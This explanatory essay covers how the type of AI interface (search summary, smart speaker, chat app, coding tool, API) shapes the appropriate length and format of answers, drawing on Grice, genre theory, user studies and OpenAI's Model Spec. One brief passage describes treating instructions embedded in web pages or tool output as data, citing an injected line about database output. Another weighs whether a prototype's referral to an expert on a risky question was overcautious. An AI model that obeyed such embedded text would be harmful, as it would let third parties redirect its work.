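# How the type of interface changes what counts as appropriate AI behavior

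## Background: what people expect of a query and of a conversation

An AI interface is where a person or program exchanges text or speech with a model, such as a search page, a smart speaker, a chat window, or a code editor. Companies often use the same language model in several interfaces. People behave differently in each and want different responses. Someone who types "how long boil egg" into a search box wants a number of minutes. The same person might spend an hour planning a dinner in a chat app, changing the menu twice, and would find replies that were only numbers useless.

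An *interface genre* is a recognizable type of exchange with an AI, such as a search query or an open chat, with shared expectations about how each side behaves. In a *query-answer setting*, a person asks one thing and expects a short, direct answer. In a *conversational setting*, the person and the AI can exchange many messages, called turns, with no fixed end. In *programmatic use*, software receives the model's output, and a person may never see it.

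### Where the idea of a genre comes from

Carolyn Miller, a rhetorician at North Carolina State University, argued in the 1984 article "Genre as Social Action" that a genre is better understood as something people do than as a way of sorting works by content. *Genre as Social Action (1984), Revisited 30 Years Later (2014)* defines a genre as a typified response to a recurrent situation (Miller, 2014). When a situation keeps coming up, people find a way of handling it that becomes a form both parties recognize. For example, job applicants and employers both know roughly what a cover letter has to do. Nobody keeps an official list of genres. Old ones die and new ones appear all the time (NC State News, 2014).

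Miller came to the idea by studying the failure of early Environmental Impact Statements. In 1969 the US Congress began requiring federal agencies to write them for major projects. By 1975 there were about 10,000, and by the end of 1977 plaintiffs had filed 938 lawsuits against agencies under the law. Critics found the statements both too long and too thin to base a decision on. Miller concluded that the early statements were not a genre. They shared a label and a legal function, but their several groups of readers each wanted something different and had no common understanding of what the document was for. A general-purpose chat app runs a similar risk, since its users type into the same box for very different purposes.

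JoAnne Yates and Wanda Orlikowski, who study organizations, applied the idea to the workplace. *Genres of Organizational Communication* (Yates and Orlikowski, 1992) treats the memo, the proposal and the meeting as genres and distinguishes them from the media that carry them, so a meeting held by telephone is still a meeting. A later field study, *Genre Systems* (Orlikowski and Yates, 1998), analyzed 492 messages that three teams at one company posted in shared messaging software over eight months. Almost half the messages belonged to one of three routines: arranging a meeting, collecting contributions in one place, or drafting a document together. Each routine gave the participants expectations about why they were communicating, what to say, in what form, to whom, when and where.

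People do not always meet these expectations, though. Orlikowski and Yates hold that genres "shape, but do not determine" what people do, and their data support this, since 22 of the 41 drafts that team members posted for comment got no reply.

The difference between genre and medium matters for AI. Miller and a student, Dawn Shepherd, analyzed the blog as a genre in 2004. In 2009 they decided that it is a medium, because a personal diary and a political blog serve different needs even though they look much the same on the page. They also suggested that people tend to confuse medium and genre while a medium is new, and people seem to be doing this with chat windows. One window can hold a one-line query, a tutoring session and a long account of a divorce, so the product's name is only a first clue to the setting.

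### "Say enough and no more"

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known account of what people expect of each other in conversation. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) observed that talk is usually a cooperative effort with some common purpose. From this he derived the *cooperative principle*, which is that speakers should contribute what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at that stage. He placed four groups of maxims under this principle.

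- Quantity: give as much information as the current purpose requires, and no more.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, which includes avoiding ambiguity, being brief and being orderly.

Grice illustrated his maxim of quantity with a car repair. If I am mending a car and need four screws, I expect my helper to hand me four, rather than two or six. The right amount depends on the purpose of the exchange and what it requires at that moment.

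A query and a conversation differ in how their purpose is set. Grice noted that the purpose of an exchange may be fixed from the start, for instance by an opening question, or may evolve as people talk, and that in casual conversation it can be so loose that almost anything goes. Someone who asks a smart speaker for the weather has fixed the purpose before the machine responds. In a chat over the garden wall (Grice's example), the only common aim may be that each person goes along with the other's passing interests for a while, so they have to work out at each turn how much is enough to say. Queries and conversations also end differently. Grice observed that partners in a cooperative transaction carry on until both are content to stop, whereas a person can close a search page without saying goodbye.

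Grice was unsure about the half of the maxim that says to give no more information than is needed. Surplus information may only waste time, but it can also raise side issues, and it can mislead because listeners assume it was included for a reason. The risk of misleading is greatest in short answers. In a two-sentence reply, a listener will reasonably take a stray caveat as a warning about their own case.

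The maxims can also conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* entry gives the standard example of a speaker who cannot be as informative as the listener wants without saying more than the evidence supports. Grice gave some maxims more weight than others, remarking that a long-winded speaker deserves milder criticism than one who says something they believe to be false. So a tight format can justify leaving things out, but not giving a false answer.

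Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022), who apply the maxims to AI in *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, agree that the maxims are too vague to guide a system until someone specifies the domain of discourse. For example, scientific claims need evidence, while democratic debate needs civility and has room for statements about one's own needs and identity that no one can check against the world. In storytelling, factual truth hardly matters. But they think that quantity, unlike quality, may mean much the same thing across domains. If they are right, it is unclear why the length of an answer should change with the interface.

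The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Their domains are kinds of discourse with different aims, and the same domain can come up in different interfaces. A person can type a scientific question into a search box or discuss it for an hour. Their own account of science allows for this kind of variation. A journal article needs precise language and citations, a school textbook simplifies, and two scientists talking informally share untested hunches. All three are science, but the amount worth saying differs, so a uniform rule about quantity can still call for one sentence in one place and five paragraphs in another.

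### What users have told researchers

Genre theory suggests that people will have settled expectations of familiar interfaces and muddled expectations of new ones. The direct evidence comes from small studies, but it mostly supports this.

People's expectations of voice assistants are well established. For *What Makes a Good Conversation?*, Clark, Doyle and colleagues (2019) interviewed 17 university students and staff for about 40 minutes each. The interviewer first asked what makes a good conversation between people and wrote down the qualities each participant named, then brought up machines and went through the same list again. Because machines came up only after the list was made, participants couldn't tailor it to Siri or Alexa.

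Participants used the same words for conversations with people and with machines, but meant different things by them. Trust between friends meant being able to share something personal, while trust in a machine meant data security. For a machine, listening meant accurate speech recognition, and common ground, which two people build together, meant remembering its owner's preferences. Participants described talking with machines in almost purely transactional terms, and one compared it to fetching a hammer to put in a nail. Some could imagine a machine keeping an isolated person company, but they did not want that for themselves.

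Clark and colleagues concluded that designers should stop imitating human conversation and treat talk with machines as "a new genre of conversation, with its own rules, norms and expectations". They suggested modelling it at first on conversations with strangers or at a service desk. Their interviews, however, predate chat assistants that run on large language models. Most participants had used a voice assistant, though usually not often, and nobody talked to one during the study. The results are decent evidence of what people had learned to expect from the voice assistants of 2019, but weak evidence of what people want from a machine that can hold a conversation.

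In *Exploring Conversational Search With Humans, Assistants, and Wizards*, Vtyurina, Savenkov and colleagues (2017) gave 21 university students three research tasks to complete by text chat, with up to ten minutes for each. The chat partners were Google Assistant, a human expert, and a supposedly automatic system whose replies secretly came from a researcher. On a five-point scale, satisfaction averaged 2.9 for Google Assistant, 4.1 for the human expert and 3.8 for the supposedly automatic system, and the difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Participants were willing to converse with what they believed was a machine, provided it could follow them. Four found it a burden to chat with someone they knew was human, because they worried about social norms such as not asking too much.

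The students could not agree on what made a good answer. Some wanted the question answered with as little extra as possible, and complained that even the human's replies were too long. Others wanted the surrounding context, including things they had not thought to ask about. They all used the same chat window, so the interface did not determine how much information they considered enough.

People's confusion about what to expect shows more clearly in chat-based search with a real language model. In *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search*, Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people use four prototypes that combined GPT-4 with web search. The participants thought aloud during four tasks: finding a recipe substitute, exploring an art movement, choosing an email service and identifying a mushroom. All of them had regularly used chat assistants for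 search over the past year, yet they had no common picture of the system. Six compared it to a person (an entry-level assistant, an expert, a coworker or a salesman). More compared it to other technology, such as autocomplete, and they disagreed about whether a search engine was a fair comparison. Degachi and colleagues concluded that the expectations were broad and did not converge.

The logs also show mixed use. Of 133 messages to the prototypes, 66 were new queries, 42 followed up on an earlier answer, and 25 were attempts to repair an unsatisfactory one. Fifteen of the repairs came after the system failed to answer the question, and only two came because the answer was too long. Participants did agree that they wanted to save time, though several also spent extra time checking the answers elsewhere. They were young, technical and highly educated, and came from the researchers' own networks,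 so the proportions may not hold for other people. Their lack of agreement on other points is harder to dismiss, because one would expect a group this similar to agree more than the public does.

### Three senses of "appropriate"

On risky topics, a prototype sometimes referred participants to a human expert instead of answering. Many were disappointed, though some thought this was the safe response. One participant said the system had done "a spectacular job in like not killing me" and then complained that it had not completed the task.

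Was the referral appropriate? It depends on which of three questions one is asking.

A response can be judged by whether the user *expected* it, whether it *served* the user, and whether a *social norm* permits it. Participants expected at least some constructive guidance, so a bare referral failed the first test. A referral serves someone about to cook the mushroom far better than a confident mistake would, even if it annoys them, but it is nearly useless to someone who only wondered what was growing under the hedge. Whether a social norm permits the response depends on what people outside the exchange would approve of or object to.

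Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, give the most detailed account of the social sense in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They hold that a behavior is normative when a widely shared pattern of approval and disapproval encourages it. They ask the reader to imagine a phone with two apps, one for tech support and one for comedy writing. The same model runs both, with the same abilities, but what it can appropriately say depends on the app. By opening the comedy app, a person signals that they accept the norms of comedy, so a later complaint about a joke in the answer carries little weight.

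This thought experiment works partly because the two labels are so narrow, whereas a general chat app has one icon for everything. Leibo and colleagues complain that such systems tend to fall back on the manner of a corporate customer-service representative. They see the logic, since the system does represent a company, but think it wastes much of the technology's value. They also warn that "appropriate" does not mean "morally good". Whole societies once considered slavery appropriate, and a response can satisfy every norm of its setting and still be bad for the person who receives it.

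Anyone judging a model's behavior should say which sense of "appropriate" they mean, because each calls for different evidence. User ratings mostly reflect whether the behavior matched what users expected. In the study by Degachi and colleagues, participants welcomed links to sources and used them to check answers, which presumably served them. Yet their average satisfaction was 5.00 out of 7 for the prototype that showed only an answer and 4.60 for the one that added sources. It fell to 3.38 when the prototype also showed the search query, then rose to 4.33 when it also indicated whether the sources supported the answer. Everyone used the prototypes in that order, so fatigue or growing suspicion may explain some of the drop. Still, a company that tuned its product only on those scores might be tempted to remove the links.

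### The main interfaces

The interfaces in the table differ in who receives the answer and how much of the purpose is settled before the model responds. The entries describe typical use, and all have exceptions.

| Interface | Setting | Who or what receives the output | Usual exchange | How the purpose is set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search summary | Query-answer | A person scanning a results page | One query, one short answer near a list of links | By the query |
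| Voice speaker | Query-answer | A person listening, often while doing something else | One request, then one spoken answer or confirmation | By the request |
| Chat app | Conversational, though many people also use it for single queries | A person reading, who can reply | Anything from one turn to hundreds | Often develops along the way |
| Coding tool | Part conversation, part programmatic use | A developer, along with the files and programs that the output changes | An instruction, then edits, test runs and reports | By the task, with revisions as problems turn up |
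| Companion app | Conversational | A person who comes back for the company | Open-ended talk over days or months | The talk is itself much of the purpose |
| API | Programmatic use | A developer's software, sometimes with a person behind it | Text in, text out, often in a format the software needs | By the developer, in advance |

The API lets developers send text to a model and get text back without using the company's own app. Unlike the other interfaces, it is closer to a medium than a genre, in Miller's terms. Developers can use it to sort a million invoices that no one will read or to build a chat app.

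Almost any of these interfaces might receive the question "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" One person types it into a search box in the pharmacy aisle. Another asks the kitchen speaker with the packet already open. A third asks a chat app forty minutes into a conversation about a bad back, and a fourth asks a companion app late at night, between complaints about a sister. A pharmacy's software sends the question through the API and has room on the screen for only two lines of reply. A developer who takes no tablets pastes it into a coding tool as test input for a medicine-reminder app.

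## Working out which setting the model is in

In all six cases the model receives the same nine words about ibuprofen, with no view of the pharmacy aisle, the kitchen or the two-line display. A language model's input is text, sometimes with images or audio, so it has to infer the setting from whatever comes with the question.

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, describes a model's input as a list of messages (OpenAI, 2025). The application assigns each message a role that shows whether it came from OpenAI, a developer, a user, the model itself, or a tool such as a web browser. The messages don't describe the screen or the person in front of it unless someone included that information.

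### What the model has to go on

The best evidence is usually the *system prompt*, a set of instructions that the company or developer running the product places before the conversation. One line in it can settle the question, such as a note that a loudspeaker will read the model's answers aloud. Many system prompts are less useful, because a developer might specify a cheerful tone and a list of forbidden topics but never mention whether the customer can reply.

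A missing system prompt is also a clue. Consumer chat apps normally supply one, so a message without one has probably come through the API, from a developer who is trying out the model or running a script. But it might have come from a finished app whose developer never wrote any instructions. OpenAI accepts that in API applications the model cannot know whether there is an end user separate from the developer, or what that user sees. If the message is a question about ibuprofen, the model should therefore write an answer that a patient could safely act on, even though the sender is more likely to be a developer.

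A required output format is the strongest sign of programmatic use. Developers can attach a JSON schema, which is a template listing the fields their software expects, or ask for the code and nothing else. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks for a basic HTML form, tells the model to respond with just the form, and adds "with no markdown formatting". OpenAI wants the model to return the bare form, because the developer may be inserting it directly into a file. If the developer leaves out those last four words, OpenAI wants a friendly "Sure!" followed by the form.

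However, a user may be present even when the output format is strict. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer requires every reply to be a function call, a structured message that the app's code handles. One of the available functions sends the user a question, so the model can still get an answer from a person even though its output goes to software first.

A model can also infer its setting from the tools it has. A model that can edit files and run tests is probably in a coding tool, and one that can set kitchen timers is probably in a smart speaker. A wrong guess can do more harm when the model has tools, since a model that can send email or delete files may do something it cannot undo.

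Audio input suggests that the user may want to hear the answer, but it is unreliable on its own because people also send voice notes and read the replies. Many voice products also transcribe speech before it reaches the model, so a spoken question looks just like a typed one.

Wording is weaker evidence still. "How long boil egg" reads like a search query, but people type that way into chat apps as well.

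Earlier turns show what kind of exchange has developed. When a model cannot tell a follow-up from a change of subject, OpenAI wants it to lean toward assuming the earlier context still applies, and to consider how much time has passed between messages. But the history may be incomplete or inaccurate. In a very long ChatGPT conversation, the app drops part of it, and the user may not know which part the model still has. Developers can also send messages labeled as the model's that it didn't write.

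Text inside a web page, a quoted document or a tool's output may also look like a cue. OpenAI gives such text no authority by default. If a page contains the line "your output goes straight to a database", the model should treat it as part of the page's contents and not change how it responds.

### How OpenAI's rule changed

The Model Spec has had a rule about the model's setting since its first version in May 2024, and OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists it among the default behaviors. Developers had a switch called "interactive", which was true by default. With it on, the model could ask clarifying questions, offer follow-ups and put code in a formatted block. With it off, the model had to return exactly what the last message asked for, in the exact format requested, and go ahead even if the request was somewhat ambiguous. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) quoted the rule in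 *On OpenAI's Model Spec* and thought it a good default.

With a switch, the model doesn't have to guess which setting it is in, but the switch only works if developers know about it and set it correctly. It also has only two positions, which is too few for some interfaces. For example, someone using a smart speaker can answer a question but has no use for a code block.

By October 2025 OpenAI had removed the switch, and the only setting it still listed for messages was a cap on output length. The behaviors reserved for interactive settings stayed the same, but the model now had to infer whether they applied. It was supposed to assume it was talking to a live human unless someone specified programmatic output, either with a JSON schema or with an instruction such as "just the code, with no formatting".

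OpenAI classed the rule as a guideline, its weakest kind of instruction. OpenAI (2025) had explained in the February 2025 version that context alone can override a guideline. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing without mentioning it. A schema is the clearest signal of programmatic use, but a model could therefore reasonably infer such use from other evidence, such as forty earlier requests that each got a one-word label in reply.

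Whether a live human is the right default depends on which mistake is worse. If the model wrongly assumes a human, a program gets "Sure!" in front of its HTML. The page looks wrong or the program fails, so the developer adds an instruction. If the model wrongly assumes a program, a person gets bare output without a warning they needed, and may never find out that it was missing. The second mistake is harder to notice and fix, which favors OpenAI's default of assuming a live human. The argument is weaker for large automated jobs, where months may pass before anyone notices that every record in a database begins with "Sure!"

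OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec again on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment for situations their instructions do not cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision adds a subsection on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's view of what people want. Cornelißen's *OpenAI's Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed style rules and wants style to follow users' preferences more closely.

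In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found that guidelines remain weak defaults that context can override. Under the new pages on context, the model should adjust to what it knows about a user, but should not overgeneralize, override the details of a request or reveal private information.

It is unclear what happened to the interactive/programmatic rule. None of the sixteen headings in Mowshowitz's comparison refers to it. The comparison lists changes, so the rule would be absent if OpenAI had kept it as it was. But because the rule covers code blocks and follow-up questions, OpenAI could also have removed it with the style guidance, or in August 2026, when it removed guidance meant for older models (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). Developers who depend on bare output are therefore safer asking for it explicitly.

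Anthropic's counterpart to the Model Spec is Claude's constitution, which sets out the character and conduct Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes the constitution as explaining the context in which Claude operates and the reasons behind Anthropic's intentions. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue.

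The two approaches could treat a message with no system prompt differently. With a default, the model assumes a live human straight away. A model that reasons from an understanding of its deployment would consider who sends such messages, conclude that the sender is probably a developer, and then weigh what would happen if it were someone else. This reasoning should carry over better to unlisted settings, such as a car dashboard. OpenAI defends written defaults as more predictable and argues that it is impractical for a model to derive them from higher principles on the fly. Both companies warn that their models do not always follow the documents.

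### A bug that nobody asked about

OpenAI illustrates the difference between the two settings with a short, buggy Python function that should return the smallest number in a list. The function starts with a minimum of 0 and replaces it with any smaller number it finds. If every number is positive, none is smaller than 0, so the function returns 0. For a list of 3, 5 and 8, it should return 3.

In an example from OpenAI, a developer gives the model code with a possible bug and asks it to add type annotations, which label the kind of data each variable holds, and output only the modified code. The model should add the labels, change 0 to 0.0 to match its label, and return the code without fixing the bug. OpenAI counts fixing the bug as a violation, even though the fix in its example would work. When a user makes the same request in a chat without the "output only" line, the model should return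 the same code, then explain the change to 0.0, point out the possible bug and suggest starting from the first number in the list.

The setting changes what the model tells the person but not the edit it makes. In both settings, the model has good reason to leave the bug alone, because the developer asked only for labels and may have other code that depends on the function's odd behavior. If a silent fix broke that code, nobody would know where to look.

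Silence about the bug is harder to defend. A developer who asks for bare code is probably thinking about format, and would presumably still want to know that the function doesn't work. Mowshowitz suggested in 2024 that the model might leave the bug in place and add a comment to the code. Programs skip comments when they run, so this would rarely break anything.

Another example in the Model Spec partly supports the idea. A developer asks for a translation from Python to JavaScript and wants only valid code back. OpenAI's approved answer opens with a comment that the code is meant for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. But that comment records an assumption behind the model's own work, not a criticism of the developer's. For edits, OpenAI wants the model to change only what the developer asked it to change, and to add no remarks when software will receive the result.

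A mistaken comment in a file can also mislead readers for years. Mowshowitz's draft comment warned that a bug kept the function from ever returning a negative number, but the bug actually keeps it from returning a positive one.

Whether the model should mention the bug depends on how much the bug matters. If the function is a homework exercise, or if the developer has tests that would catch the error, staying silent does little harm. If the function picks the lowest reading from a set of pressure sensors, a false 0 could shut down a plant, and silence is hard to excuse when a comment would fit in the requested format. If the format has no room for a comment, the model has to use a notes field, if there is one, or break the format. OpenAI reserves breaking format for cases where no answer in the format would respect a higher-level instruction, and an ordinary bug is far from meeting that condition.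 Developers can avoid the dilemma by including an optional "warnings" field.

### The interface does not settle what the person wants

A model can identify the setting correctly and still misjudge what the person needs. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (Allu and Kagan, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which people with only a vague idea of what they wanted did worst in chat. One might expect a conversation to suit these people best, and a search form to suit people with a precise target.

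The researchers asked residents of New York and New Jersey to search several thousand real events in New York City and choose their favorite. Of 389 recruits, 362 remained after exclusions. The researchers randomly assigned 104 to a page of filters (menus for date and type of event, plus a keyword box), 156 to a chat window and 102 to a hybrid page with both. The chat model could recommend only events from the same catalog. Participants then chose between their event and a series of cash amounts up to $50. One in 20 received a real ticket or the money, which gave participants a reason to answer honestly.

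Allu and Kagan had predicted that people would value their choices more after chat than after filters, but the average valuation was $24.97 with chat, $27.93 with filters and $30.44 with the hybrid. Only the difference between chat and the hybrid was statistically significant. Chat users also took longer (3.57 minutes, against 2.75 with filters and 2.91 with the hybrid) and rated their chosen event lower (5.32 out of 7, against 5.88 with filters and 6.04 with the hybrid). Both rating differences were significant.

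The differences in value were concentrated among the 35% of participants who reported having no particular event in mind. In this group, chat users valued their choice an estimated $15.89 less than filter users and $21.14 less than hybrid users. Among everyone else, the interfaces made no significant difference. The group with no event in mind had only about 127 people across three interfaces, so the exact amounts are uncertain. Participants also described their intentions after searching, which may have affected how they remembered them.

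The way chat users searched may explain their lower valuations. The catalog had three broad categories (music, sports, and arts and theater), which the filter page showed in a menu. Chat users searched an average of 1.10 categories, compared with 1.87 for filter users. Chat users also made about twice as many searches for things the catalog did not contain, and one asked for food events. The researchers estimate that they spent 36.8% of the session typing and waiting, compared with 2.6% for filter users. They also more often settled for one of the first ten results. Because users were randomly assigned to an interface, the interface caused these habits. Allu and Kagan caution that the habits may not have caused the lower valuations.

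The researchers tried three models in the chat window, one much older than the others, and found no significant differences between them. This is weak evidence that the model's behavior is unimportant, because the models only worded the replies. The same separate system turned each message into a search and picked the events, so no model could respond to "something fun on Friday" by fetching a play, a concert and a basketball game to see which one the user liked.

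Someone who types an open-ended request into a chat app may therefore need some of what a menu provides. A model could start by naming the kinds of event available and narrow down from there. Allu and Kagan did not test this kind of reply, but it would be easy to try.

### Mixed cases

The setting and the user's words sometimes suggest different kinds of response. Suppose someone types "mum died sunday what do i do about her bank account" into a search box. A search box calls for a short answer to a single question, but "mum died sunday" is the sort of thing people tell a friend. It helps to choose the format based on the setting and use the words to work out what the person needs.

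1. Look for an explicit statement of where the output goes, in the system prompt or a required format, and follow it if there is one.
2. Otherwise weigh the tools, the type of input, the earlier turns and the wording together. Assume a live human unless they clearly point to software.
3. Work out what the person needs from what they wrote, including anything personal they chose to mention.
4. If two readings remain plausible, write something that works under both. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 Model Spec takes a similar line on ambiguous questions.
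5. Check whether the person can reply. If they can't, leave out anything that depends on a reply.

In the search box, this leads to a few words of condolence, then advice to notify the bank and a list of the documents it will probably ask for. An invitation to talk about the loss would be useless because the page has nowhere to reply. In a chat app, the same answer is a good first turn, and the person can continue the conversation however they like. If the message reaches software that sorts a bank's email, the model should return only a category, choosing "bereavement" if the developer provided that option.

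Later messages often show that the model guessed wrong.

| Sign | Probable mistake |
|---|---|
| The person repeats the question and adds "just" or "only" | The model treated a query as a conversation |
| The person answers a bare result with "why?" or "is that safe?" | The model treated a conversation as a query |
| The person asks what the brackets and field names are for | The model took a human for a program |
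| The same request arrives again word for word, or with a formatting error attached | The model added text that the software could not read |
| The person asks a speaker to repeat the answer or interrupts it | The model wrote for the page instead of the ear |

In a chat, one correction from the user should be enough to change the model's guess about its setting for the rest of the conversation. A model that writes search summaries seldom gets a correction, because the exchange ends once the summary is written. Someone at the company has to check the logs for signs of a wrong guess, such as rephrased searches and abandoned pages.

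## Choosing the length and format of an answer

Once a model has a reasonable idea of its setting, it has to decide how much to write and in what form. Grice's advice to give as much information as the purpose requires is sound, but it doesn't specify how much that is.

The length of an answer should depend most on how much is needed to answer the question. "What year did the Titanic sink?" needs only a year in any interface, even if a chat window has room for the history of the shipping line. "How should I save for retirement?" can't be answered in one line, so a search summary can only offer a starting point.

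The model then adjusts the length to suit the interface. A reader can skim past an extra paragraph if the answer comes first, but a listener has to hear every word. In a chat app, a follow-up question takes a few seconds to type, so the model can cover the main point and leave the rest until the person asks. On a plain search page, the person can't ask a follow-up, so the answer has to include whatever they need to act on it safely.

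These considerations can conflict. Someone reading a search summary can't ask a follow-up question, which is a reason to include more, but they are also scanning a page of results, which is a reason to include less. The model should give the answer and the warning most likely to change what the person does, and leave out the background. On a smart speaker, both considerations favor a short answer, because listening is slow and the person can usually ask again.

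### Reading time and listening time

A 250-word answer takes about 63 seconds to read silently at 240 words a minute and 100 seconds to hear spoken at 150 words a minute.

The reading rate comes from *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024), a meta-analysis of 190 studies with 18,573 participants. It estimates that adults read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, well below the 300 that psychologists had long quoted. Brysbaert gives 140 to 180 words a minute as the pace of an audiobook, so 150 is a realistic, if slightly slow, speed for a spoken answer.

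Both figures vary. Most adults read non-fiction at between 175 and 300 words a minute, so the 250-word answer takes them between 50 and 86 seconds. Children, older adults and people reading English as a second language are slower. A voice interface can also speak faster. According to *A Lingering Question Addressed*, several studies have found that people still understand speech well at up to 275 words a minute, which would cut the spoken answer to 55 seconds. That is probably too fast to be comfortable, though. Research on radio news that Brysbaert cites put the ideal at 170 words a minute for dense material and 190 for lighter material, at which the answer would take 88 and 79 seconds respectively.

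The averages also understate the difference, because people often don't read the whole answer. Carver, whose work Brysbaert reviews, estimated that people scan for a particular word at about 650 words a minute. At that speed, someone could find one fact in the answer in 23 seconds. Brysbaert doubts Carver's theory that readers have five "gears", but accepts that scanning is different from reading.

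Listeners can't skim a spoken answer, and Brysbaert notes that they have very little control over the pace and can't go back to a part they misunderstood. A spoken answer therefore needs its main point at the start and any essential warning right after it, in case the person leaves before the end. Tables and links don't work well in speech, and neither do long lists of options, because the listener has to remember the first option while hearing the fifth.

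### One question at three lengths

The ibuprofen question shows how much the answer can shrink. For a search summary, a model might write 48 words, which take about 12 seconds to read:

> It's best to check with a pharmacist first. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and make some blood pressure tablets less effective. It can also harm the kidneys when taken with water tablets or tablets whose names end in -pril or -sartan. Paracetamol is usually a safer painkiller for people with high blood pressure.

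The person in the pharmacy aisle can't tell the model which tablets they take, so the summary gives drug-name endings they can check against the packet. It leaves out how large the risk is, what makes it worse, and what to do about a dose they have already taken.

A kitchen speaker could manage with 25 words, or about 10 seconds of speech:

> Check with a pharmacist before you take it. Ibuprofen can raise your blood pressure, and with some blood pressure tablets it can harm your kidneys.

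This version leaves out the name endings, which are hard to catch by ear, the effect on how well the tablets work, and paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US). Paracetamol is the most debatable cut, because someone in pain will want to know what they can take instead. They can ask, but a designer who expected that many people wouldn't could reasonably make the answer three seconds longer to include it.

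In the chat app, the person has been talking about a bad back for forty minutes. Suppose they mentioned that it has hurt for a week. The model can use that, and 138 words (35 seconds of reading) seems about right:

> I'd hold off until you've checked with a pharmacist, especially since your back has hurt for a week and you would probably need more than one dose. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and make some blood pressure tablets less effective. It can also harm the kidneys, and that risk is higher with water tablets and with tablets whose names end in -pril or -sartan. The risk is highest if you take both kinds or already have kidney trouble. Paracetamol is usually safer at the dose on the packet, though it may not do much for your back. Heat and gentle movement can help too. An ibuprofen gel puts far less of the drug into your blood, but I'd check with the pharmacist before using that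 too. What are your tablets called? I can check whether they are among the riskier ones.

Even this leaves out the signs of kidney trouble and other drugs that interact with ibuprofen, but the model can add them if the person's answer makes them relevant. All three versions keep the advice to check first and the most important reason for doing so, which may be all that fits on the pharmacy's two-line display.

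Each version also opens with its verdict, so the model must work out the verdict before it starts writing, which models don't always do. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), the announcement of a new default model for ChatGPT, compares how the old and new models replied to a user who shared some algebra and asked whether it looked okay. Both began by telling the user that it was correct, then checked the solution, x = 3, and found that it didn't fit the original equation. The new model went on to find the user's mistake, while the old one wrongly concluded that the equation had no solution. Someone who reads the new model's whole reply gets the right answer, but someone who asked a smart speaker the same question might leave after hearing "yes" and miss the correction.

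### Matching the answer to the task

Experiments give some support to the idea that the right length depends on the question. The evidence is thinner than one would like.

*How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people prefer a direct answer or a longer exchange that leads up to one. The researchers built two chatbots in the workplace messaging app Slack, using GPT-4, now an old model. One bot answered immediately, while the second first asked three, five or seven questions, one at a time. Each of the 24 participants, most of them students, asked each bot three questions. Eight participants used each of the second bot's three settings.

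The questions came from the Reddit forum AskReddit. Raters in an earlier study had scored them for how well they suited a conversation, and the researchers took the 20 highest and the 20 lowest. "Recommendation for a vacuum cleaner?" tied for first place with "What happens after we die?" A good vacuum recommendation depends on the asker's floors, pets and budget, so perhaps a question suits a conversation when its answer varies from person to person, even if the topic is mundane.

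Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5:

| Type of question | Direct answer | After 3 questions | After 5 | After 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suits a conversation | 3.64 | 3.44 | 3.57 | 4.33 |
| Does not | 4.36 | 4.13 | 4.20 | 4.17 |

For questions that suited a conversation, the version that asked seven questions did significantly better than the direct answer (p = 0.041), while the versions that asked three or five did not. But the seven-question version's average of 4.33 comes from only 12 conversations, and with this many comparisons, one result at that significance level could be due to chance.

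Crowd workers who read the transcripts disagreed with the participants about the longest version. Their helpfulness ratings peaked at 4.08 with five questions and fell to 3.89 with seven. The participants may have valued an answer that fitted their own circumstances, which an outsider could not easily judge. They may also have wanted to feel that ten minutes of answering questions had been worthwhile. Huang and colleagues conclude that no fixed number of turns is best, since one incisive question can replace several poor ones.

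A larger and more recent experiment, reported in *Fit Matters* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), varied the content of the answer. It was based on construal-level theory, the psychological theory that people think about distant things in general terms and near things in detail. For example, someone flying to Paris tomorrow wants opening hours and prices, while someone considering Paris for next year wants to know what kind of trip it would be.

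The researchers gave 464 people a travel-planning task that was near or far, in either time or place. Each person saw either general or detailed information, with or without images. That makes 16 combinations, with 29 people in each if the groups were equal.

When the level of detail matched the distance of the trip, people saw less risk in their decision and felt more confident about it. They also found the information more useful, credible and enjoyable, and were more willing to use such a system. Detailed answers took more mental effort, but for a near trip the effort seemed worthwhile. Images improved the detailed answers but had little effect on the general ones.

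These outcomes are mostly people's impressions, so they don't show that anyone planned a better trip, and the results may not hold for other tasks. Still, the experiment suggests that two 200-word answers about Paris can both be the right length while only one suits the traveler. A model can often choose the suitable one based on the request, since people tend to mention when they are going.

The right length for an answer also depends on how urgent the current step of a task is. Yang and colleagues cite a study by Frummet and Elsweiler in which people who were cooking generally preferred replies of about a sentence, but wanted much shorter ones at time-sensitive steps, such as heating food in oil. A kitchen speaker that gives equally long replies at every step will be too slow at the urgent ones.

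### What people do after an answer

Records of people's browsing give a different kind of evidence, about whether an answer is the end of the matter.

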